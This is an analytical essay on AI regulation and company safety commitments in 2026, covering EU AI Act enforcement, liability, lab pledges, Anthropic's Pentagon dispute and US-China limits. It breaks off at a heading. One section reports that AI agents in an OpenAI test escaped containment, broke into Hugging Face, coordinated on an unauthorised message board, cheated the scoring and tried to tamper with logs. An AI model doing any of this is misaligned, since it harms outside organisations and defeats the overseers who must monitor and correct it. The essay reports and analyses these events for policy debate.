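According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so for an intentional or negligent breach, misleading answers or a refusal to give access. It must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, lower or raise the fine.

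A fine of 3 per cent of sales would be €1.8 billion for a company with €60 billion in sales. Anthropic is roughly that size. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion a year at that rate, according to a securities filing reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. If Anthropic spread that spending evenly over ten years, a fine of 3 per cent of $68 billion would equal about eight days of it.

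A company that is growing fast faces an even smaller fine, because the Commission has to use the previous year's turnover. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A full year at that rate would put the maximum at about $170 million.

Losing the European market could cost a company far more than a fine. If a company with €60 billion in annual sales made a fifth of them in the EU, a recall of all its models there would cost it €1 billion in sales a month, and the loss would exceed the maximum fine within two months. But a recall would also take the models away from European businesses and hospitals that rely on them, so the Commission has good reason to hesitate.

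### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability in an environment it believed was isolated, but the agents reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face and got into five customer datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a legal complaint described in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it alone, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test.

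Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, then examined the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately were using an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a way to cheat throughout the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. Hugging Face thought the agents had come for the answers to the test, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI was scoring them.

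In August, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). No regulator had ordered it to. The accident had led one of the main competitors to slow down, at least for a time.

American states reacted before Congress did. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 4 August as part of a group of states, and the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena later that month. Both attorneys general are Republicans. California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November.

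Bonta's suit relies on two general laws not written for AI. One bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other covers public nuisances, which interfere with rights a community shares. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

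The suit seeks $2,500 for each violation of the business-practices law by each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI misled. Bonta also wants a judge to order the company to give up any profits from the practices and to change them. The order to change them could matter more than the money, because it could set conditions for OpenAI's future tests.

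### Whether EU law covers testing

The Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in the autumn. Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office had found that the documents both companies volunteered were insufficient. Its questions covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape, as well as outside evaluation and monitoring how people use the models.

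Formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. The main legal doubt, raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), is whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test.

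The Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market or into service. It also exempts models built and used solely for scientific research. On a plain reading, the Act therefore doesn't apply to a hacking test of an unreleased model.

Pistillo (2025) interprets these exemptions more narrowly in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memo written for the safety organisation Apollo Research before the break-in. Under the Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's own use in the EU. A company whose European staff work with an unreleased model may therefore have already put it into service, which would end the exemption for testing.

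Pistillo also thinks the exemption for scientific research is narrow, because the Act separates such research from "product-oriented" work without defining either. The EU's chemicals law makes a similar distinction, and limits scientific research to controlled conditions and less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, training a small model to study how deception arises would be exempt, while using AI to improve a company's next product would not. The analogy is imperfect because some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are very large.

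This reading works better for a model that employees use every day than for one still being tested. Pistillo accepts that the Act probably doesn't cover testing done before any deployment, including deployment inside the company. It would also be hard to show that the model was used in the EU if OpenAI ran its test entirely in the United States.

The Commission may have a better argument, because the developer of a model that the Act covers must manage its systemic risks throughout the model's life, including before its release. If OpenAI sells a model in Europe, the Commission could ask whether it managed that model's risks properly while testing it. Stanciuc's account supports this argument, citing people familiar with the matter who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. No court has yet ruled on this.

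Legislators could amend the EU AI Act to cover internal use explicitly. California's frontier law already makes large developers assess and manage catastrophic risks from models that they use only internally. But a broad rule could burden university researchers. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers outside the exemptions face the same duties as Meta or Google. A rule that covered only dangerous tests by the largest developers would spare universities most of that burden.

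### When the rules go out of date

The Act's timetable illustrates Collingridge's dilemma, in which control comes either too early or too late. The Act took effect in August 2024, and the power to fine developers of general-purpose models followed two years later. A Council of the EU document cites British tests in which the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete alone has been doubling over months, not years. If that length doubled every six months, it grew sixteenfold over those two years.

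Legislators had anticipated the danger, since developers already had to assess the risk of escape from human control. But the break-in came about three weeks before the Commission could fine anyone.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct later. The Act partly does this by setting the results that developers must achieve and leaving the methods to codes and standards, which are quicker to revise than a statute. Legislators could also give a rule an expiry date to force a review. In a race, however, an expiry date would give the rule's opponents a regular chance to end it.

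The computing threshold can go out of date. When the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained the threshold of 10^25, training a model with that much computation cost tens of millions of euros. The Astral Codex Ten essay puts the cost of training GPT-6 at $25 billion or more, so the threshold now also covers models far behind the frontier.

Better methods also let developers build equally capable models with less computing. If the computing needed halves every year, a model as capable as one at the threshold in 2024 would need only a quarter as much in 2026, putting it below the threshold. Distillation makes it even easier to build capable models that stay below the threshold.

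The Commission can change the threshold, excuse a model above it that isn't among the most advanced, or designate a dangerous model below it. This flexibility is better than a fixed threshold, but officials can use it well only if they know what each model can do.

### What inspectors don't know

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, with 38 on its AI safety team, according to Soares. The Commission has proposed 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. The office's staff supervise companies that don't always know what their own systems are doing. OpenAI, for example, was slow to notice its agents' attack. The staff also depend heavily on what companies choose to report. If California's complaint is right, the public heard about only a third of the incidents OpenAI knew of.

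Outside experts can help by alerting the EU's AI Office to systemic risks. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists 60 who can do this. The panel held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October. One member, Hjalmar Wijk of METR, had helped investigate the break-in at OpenAI. He and two colleagues worked there for six days in all, according to the copy of their report on beSpacific (2026).

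METR could investigate only because OpenAI gave it access. METR wants companies to log such incidents and, ideally, independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* suggested that the law should force companies to accept investigations once an incident is severe enough. The commenter's model was the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes and does not need an airline's permission to do so. An AI investigator with the same independence would learn much more than one who has to negotiate access.

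### Military and national-security work

The AI Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). If a defence ministry had run the July test for purely military reasons, this exclusion could have applied, even though the escaped agents would have been just as dangerous.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. A company that sells the same system to an army and to banks still has to follow the Act when selling to the banks. The line is less clear for police and intelligence work, because national security is hard to separate from public security, as Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out.

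Governments could require testing and incident reporting in their defence contracts, and give an inspector the security clearance to check compliance. Trump's June order already relies on classified tests, so secrecy does not rule out inspection. But the National Security Agency, which sets the order's threshold, uses hacking tools itself, so an inspector with no interest in acquiring the technology would be more trustworthy.

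### How companies influence the rules

Companies know more than officials about what is technically possible, so rules written without their input would probably be worse. But companies may also steer officials towards duties that are easy for companies to meet. Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice, but nearly 1,000 participants contributed to the process. The Act also leaves many technical details to standards that the Commission itself calls "industry-driven."

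Companies can also challenge a rule in court. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to disclose what data they train on, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). Disclosure could help competitors copy a company's methods. A law could reduce that risk by letting an inspector see sensitive data without making it public.

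American companies may also get help from their government. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate law on digital markets, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price." A large fine on OpenAI could provoke the same reaction. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants firm enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. By early December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers took effect, the only action the Commission had publicly confirmed was requesting information.

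One remedy is for officials to publish the changes that companies propose to a code and their reasons for accepting them. Another is to check the experts who test models for conflicts of interest. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. But few people have the skills to test models, and many of those who do have worked for the companies.

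### Alternatives to fixed limits

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum, 2025) argues that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for fixed barriers like guardrails. It recommends management-based regulation instead, which it compares to a leash because developers can move as long as a person keeps hold of the other end. Under this approach, the law requires a company to identify its own risks, plan how to control them and follow the plan, and a regulator checks that it does.

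A leash is still a guardrail in the broad sense because the law backs it, and the EU's duties on systemic risk already work much like a leash. The approach suits risks that officials can't describe in advance. Its weakness is that a company may trust its own plan too much, as OpenAI did when it believed its test was isolated. Inspectors would have to test the company's controls as well as read its plan. A few fixed rules may still be worth having, such as a ban on testing hacking agents on computers with any route to the internet.

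Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, so officials don't have to predict what will go wrong. Several US states already use general laws this way. Florida has sued OpenAI over harms such as self-harm, accusing it of putting speed to market ahead of users' safety (PBS, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). Europe has less liability law to rely on because the European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on compensation for AI harms.

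Liability does least to prevent the largest accidents. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $300 billion in damage, an expected loss of $3 billion. If the company could pay only $50 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss would be $0.5 billion, so it would have too little reason to take care. Compulsory insurance could help, because insurers would want to inspect a company before covering it, though they might struggle to price unprecedented accidents.

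Under licensing, a developer needs permission before it acts, so a regulator can prevent harm instead of punishing it. Anthropic faced a restriction similar to licensing in June, when it could not offer two models again until the US government approved. Regular pre-release tests would have clearer standards than that improvised block. But they would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents escaped while OpenAI was still testing them before release. To prevent such an attack, a licence would have to cover the laboratory itself, as it does for some work with dangerous germs. That would give the government much more control over development.

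Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Resilience means making society harder to damage, for example by repairing software, keeping backups and detecting intrusions early. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack without help from OpenAI or any regulator. These defences also work against foreign models and developers who ignore the law, so a government can strengthen them whatever its rivals do. But Hugging Face is a technology company, and a small hospital could not have done the same. Defenders might also fail against a much more capable system, so resilience is a poor substitute for keeping such a system under control.

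### Which limits come from the race

Most of these limits would exist even without an AI race. The EU's chemicals law also has lighter rules for scientific research, although governments don't talk about a race to make new chemicals. The exclusion for national security exists partly because EU member states kept responsibility for it. Bank regulators know less than banks do, and companies lobby in every industry. Collingridge described his dilemma decades before governments began to worry about falling behind in AI.

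The race makes several of these failures worse. Faster development leaves less time to write rules, and companies have more reason to hide both their methods and their mistakes from competitors. The race also gives governments a reason to reject some of the fixes, especially licences for laboratories and controls on internal tests, because these could directly delay frontier development. It gives them much less reason to reject hiring inspectors, reporting incidents or helping hospitals defend themselves, because none of these has to delay a training run.

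Even controls on testing may delay a developer less than they seem to. OpenAI slowed its own development after its agents escaped, so a rule that kept them contained might have left the company further ahead.

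## Do companies keep ethical commitments when rivals do not share them?

AI companies sometimes keep commitments their rivals don't share, even when doing so loses them business. In 2026 Anthropic lost its work for the US Defense Department because it would not drop two limits on military use. But companies can rewrite most of their own commitments, and several have weakened one, citing competition. A promise is least likely to last if it could force a company to stop for an unknown length of time while its rivals carry on.

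### Four kinds of promise

Published principles are the easiest commitments to change. Google adopted its AI principles in 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and promised not to design AI for weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025, without needing anyone's permission. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained in a blog post that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development.

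OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words. A usage policy has more force than a list of principles because customers agree to it, so the company can cut off those who break it. But the company can still change the policy or negotiate different terms with a large customer.

Safety frameworks are more specific. For example, one might require a company to add stronger filters and guard a model's weights better before releasing it if the model can give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google followed. California's frontier law has made these documents partly enforceable since January 2026, because the largest developers must follow the frameworks they publish. The state can fine a developer for violating its framework, but the developer can avoid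 the fine by weakening the framework first. The new version must still cover the topics the law lists, and the developer must publish it and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

Companies sign joint pledges, usually at a government's invitation. The latest is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of independent directors oversees everyone. The accord creates no legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that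 Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing."

| Kind of promise | Who can change it | What breaking it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Published principles | The company's leaders | Criticism and staff protests |
| Usage policy | The company | A customer can lose access; a company that ignores breaches risks its reputation |
| Safety framework | The company's leaders or board | Up to $1 million per violation in California, and reputation elsewhere |
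| Joint pledge | The signatories, any of whom can also ignore it | Reputation, and perhaps the goodwill of the government that arranged it |

Of these commitments, a joint pledge should withstand competition best, because every signatory accepts the same burden. But it works only if each company can tell whether the others are keeping it.

### How companies scored on their pledges

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration. The commitments, made from July 2023 onwards, included testing models before release and protecting their weights. The researchers used a detailed scoring scheme that gave each company credit for what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half.

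The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent. These scores measure disclosure, and a company could guard its weights well without disclosing how. Competition gives companies a reason to guard their weights and keep their defences secret, since stolen weights would help a rival and a description of the defences might too. The low average is therefore poor evidence that companies left their weights unprotected, but it does mean that outsiders, including the other signatories, could not check how well the weights were protected.

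The Future of Life Institute graded seven companies in its July 2025 *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI as capable as people. The institute chose the criteria, so the ranking is more useful than the grades.

The penalty for breaking a joint pledge can be very light. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other companies promised to be open about how they assessed their models' risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but published its safety report only weeks later. In an open letter, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the pledge. Google said it was honouring its commitments and continued to sell the model.

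Pledges can also fail inside a company. On the day Brockman signed the White House accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's outside auditors and independent directors could help if employees can take warnings directly to them.

### Clauses about rivals

Some companies state in their safety frameworks what they will do if a competitor is less careful. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the reduction. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer."

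This escape clause limits how far OpenAI can weaken its safeguards, but the limit depends on its least careful rival. If that rival had almost no safeguards, the last condition would let OpenAI have only slightly more. The condition about overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

Anthropic's original 2023 framework committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities got ahead of its safeguards. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. The 2024 version widened the exception. If another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, on the grounds that it would add little to the risk. It would then have to admit how serious the risk was and press the American government to regulate.

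In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the new version, which still promised to delay dangerous development, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." The old policy would normally have required Anthropic to stop, though it might have allowed an exception if a rival was reckless. The new one lets Anthropic continue if a rival has merely caught up. If three evenly matched companies adopted the same clause, none of them would have to delay anything. The revision also added duties, including regular public reports on risk and more outside review, and it separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

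Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." This is a reasonable argument against one company stopping for years, but it doesn't explain why the company alone should judge whether its lead is significant, when that judgement could cost it billions of dollars.

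Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies had created the race by obstructing regulation for years. If they had tried to turn their voluntary commitments into law, he argued, competition might not have escalated. His criticism fits Anthropic much less well than the companies that lobbied for a ban on state AI laws. Anthropic supported California's frontier law and in June asked governments to make testing and outside evaluation compulsory (Anthropic, 2026).

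A clause about rivals could also strengthen a commitment. A company could promise to accept a stricter limit once named competitors did too, which is roughly what Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos about a pause. In a stag hunt, where each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, such a promise gives the others a reason to join.

### The Pentagon's demand

A few days after Anthropic loosened its framework, it refused to loosen its usage policy for the US government. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025. The dispute began with a memo of 9 January 2026, in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed officials to insert "any lawful use" into contracts, according to *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label on Anthropic* in the newsletter Chaedrol's Washington Horizon (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that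 the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States.

Amodei gave the company's reasons in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a person involved. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI, which can build a picture of anyone's life from scattered records that the government may legally buy.

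The government's case was partly about democracy. Voters, Congress and the courts can hold a government responsible for how it defends the country, and nobody elected Anthropic's managers. The Pentagon said it could not let a private company dictate how it used its tools in a national-security emergency, according to S&P Global. It also worried about reliability, because a general planning an operation needs to know that the software will work. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, is sympathetic to this concern, writing that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

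These are good reasons to buy from another company, but the government went further. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricted defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. It said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics told Axios that its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans.

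Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) quotes her as writing that "if the concern is the integrity of the operational chain of command," the department "could just stop using Claude." She noted that the government usually reserves the label for foreign intelligence agencies and terrorists. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes her finding that the stated reasons were probably "pretextual" and the real motive was retaliation. In its own records, the department cited the company's "hostile manner through the press." According to Chambers, she thought Anthropic would probably win on its claims that the government had punished it for protected speech, denied it due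 process and ignored procedures that Congress had set.

A federal judge in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful in August. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had sufficient grounds to regard building Claude further into its systems as a national-security risk. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

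Losing the contract alone would have done Anthropic little financial harm. By the third quarter of 2026 it was taking in about $185 million a day, so the full $200 million was little more than one day's revenue, though the company was smaller when it refused. The designation was a much bigger threat because it could drive away contractors as well as the Pentagon. Anthropic held to its limits anyway, and it also benefited, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the refusal.

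The company kept its commitment despite government pressure and a competitor's willingness to take the work. But the commitment did much less to restrain the military, which had another supplier within hours. A company can promise to limit its own model's uses, but only a law could stop the Pentagon from using any company's model for mass surveillance.

### The call for a slower pace

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Trent (2026) reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis expressed agreement within hours. Trump refused to back a slowdown, and David Sacks replied that companies could slow down without the government.

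Sacks had a point, since no law stops a company from training its next model later. Altman seemed to accept part of it, saying OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But an agreement among competitors to limit progress could break competition law, and Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would need government support. AI shares fell that week, and Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, with investors adding to the pressure.

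In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry design its own restraints. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked for it to slow down, and that the company was not worried enough to delay going public. Its public offering on 19 November raised $81 billion. Karpf thinks Amodei wants rules that give Anthropic an advantage and could drop his proposals if they hindered the company.

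A common speed limit would suit a leading company, because if everyone waits the same time, whoever is ahead stays ahead. The charge fits Amodei's other proposals less well. In his November essay he asked for the government to have the power to block models, including ones that a company uses only internally. He also said that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued, a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Both measures would apply to Amodei's own company, which had just had two models blocked. Karpf's deeper objection still stands, because a restraint that depends on one executive's conscience ends if that executive leaves or has a change of heart.

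### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators were the part of the plan that Anthropic could start alone. These are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Under Amodei's proposal, a team with offices, badges and company laptops would monitor models during training, check whether the company followed its safety policies, and report incidents. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

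Anthropic announced its first partner, the consultancy Accenture, on 18 September. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR had also begun. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic kept the right to remove some sensitive findings from what they publish.

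Anthropic used that right straight away. When METR reported that the company's progress had sped up, METR could give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions and describe what was missing, so readers know that the conclusion rests on evidence they can't examine. In this case, the evaluators still got access, but competition limited what they could tell everyone else.

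Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators who sit beside much better-paid Anthropic staff to eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop fraud at its client Enron. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has.

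Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture fits the spirit of that rule poorly, because it also sells businesses help with adopting AI and so gains when they buy more of it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

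A law could fix several of these weaknesses. It could fund evaluators through a levy on all frontier developers, bar them for a few years from taking a job at a company they had assessed, and let a regulator read whatever the company redacts. Without such a law, an evaluator's main power is to resign and explain why, which would embarrass a company that had advertised its openness.

### What changed after September

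On 30 November Amodei published a sequel that named five principles for a federal law:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would carry out compulsory tests.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would stop AI from building its own successors without human involvement.
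- The government would pace development by blocking models whose abilities had outrun their safeguards.

The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants the federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed.

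Anthropic also took some steps alone. It planned to try a 14-day waiting period after training each model that advances the frontier. It had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve weight security and the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was too slow. The company moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work, according to a TechCrunch report cited in AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026).

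Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial," since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China, but the delay set Anthropic back by less than six weeks because its other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, and thought this might be slightly too low.

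Lifland, who works on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, expects more from the waiting period. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to 14 days throughout the coming acceleration, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would add about two months to the first and three and a half to five months to the second. These figures come from a model with very wide uncertainty. Lifland welcomes the steps but thinks much more is needed, starting with a pause in AI research while governments negotiate.

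Anthropic voluntarily keeps each new model out of its research for 14 days even if its rivals don't do the same, while the proposed law would require 60 to 90 days. If a company trained four frontier models a year, its researchers would work without its newest model for 56 days a year under the voluntary rule and 240 to 360 days under the law. Few companies would accept going most of the year without their best model while a competitor used its own every day.

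Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading can have many causes, but the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that shareholders will always force a company to hurry.

OpenAI had slowed its development in August, before Amodei's first essay. In September it promised to admit evaluators and put off its sale of shares until it could "make confident safety decisions." At the same time, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord, which commits them to using outside auditors but lets them decide how to comply.

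### When a promise can outlast a rival's refusal

A company can most easily keep a promise that its rivals don't share when it knows in advance what it will lose by doing so. Anthropic could estimate roughly what it would lose from a six-week delay or from the end of a Pentagon contract. It could not estimate the loss from its 2023 promise to pause, because a pause might have lasted until somebody solved a scientific problem. That difference probably explains why Anthropic kept its limits on military use in the same week that it weakened its framework.

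Companies are also more likely to keep a commitment that benefits them whatever their rivals do. Better security for a model's weights protects them from competitors and thieves even if no other company does the same. A good reputation attracts staff. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice, an effect he calls a "race to the top."

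Mowshowitz likes the tactic but doubts the strategy of staying ahead so that other companies copy one's safety practices, because it also pushes them to build superintelligence sooner. Job candidates may also say what they think Anthropic wants to hear. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators is some evidence for Amodei's view, though it came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI had its own reasons to look careful.

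Outsiders must also be able to notice when a company breaks its word. Evaluators can use a log of when staff first used a new model for research to check whether the company kept to a 14-day wait. They would find it much harder to check whether a company still believes it has a significant lead.

Promises that meet these conditions tend to be small. They can improve one company's conduct and let it test a rule before a legislature adopts it, as Anthropic is doing with its waiting period. A slowdown long enough to matter would require a bigger sacrifice than any leading company has yet made alone, which is why Amodei wants a law. An American law could make OpenAI and Google wait as long as Anthropic does, but it could not govern training runs by Moonshot or DeepSeek in China.

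## Can rival powers agree on limits while they compete?

Rival powers can agree on limits while they compete, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972, when each had thousands of nuclear weapons ready to use against the other. A similar agreement between Washington and Beijing could bind the Chinese developers whom American law cannot reach. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk and to warn each other of accidents. According to the American side, they had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions, but none of these commitments limits how fast anyone develops AI.

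### What an agreement must supply

An agreement needs a limit that both sides can define. Engineers from rival countries could agree on whether someone had trained a model with more than 10^27 calculations, but a pledge to "develop AI responsibly" is too vague to enforce. Each side must also prefer the agreement to racing, have a way to check that the other is complying, and be able to respond to cheating in a way that leaves the cheater worse off.

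Imperfect verification can be enough to deter cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a government got 4 if both sides held back, 5 if it raced alone and 2 if both raced. Suppose a government signs an agreement and then cheats, and the other side has probability d of catching it and racing too. Cheating then has an expected value of 5(1 − d) + 2d, or 5 − 3d, while complying is worth 4. Complying is better if d is above one-third. In a stag hunt, neither side wants to race if the other holds back, so verification only has to reassure each side that the other is complying.

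Detection must also come early. If both countries hold their developers to half speed and one secretly returns to full speed, it gains half a month on the other every month. If inspectors take four months to notice, it will have a two-month head start. If that head start were valuable enough to leave the cheating country with 4.5 even after it was caught, a country would gain by cheating however good the inspectors were.

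The obvious response to cheating is to start racing again. Washington could also threaten to cut off China's access to advanced chips, but it already restricts that access, so it has less to withhold. It could instead offer to ease the restrictions in return for compliance, though that would help China catch up.

### What inspectors could check

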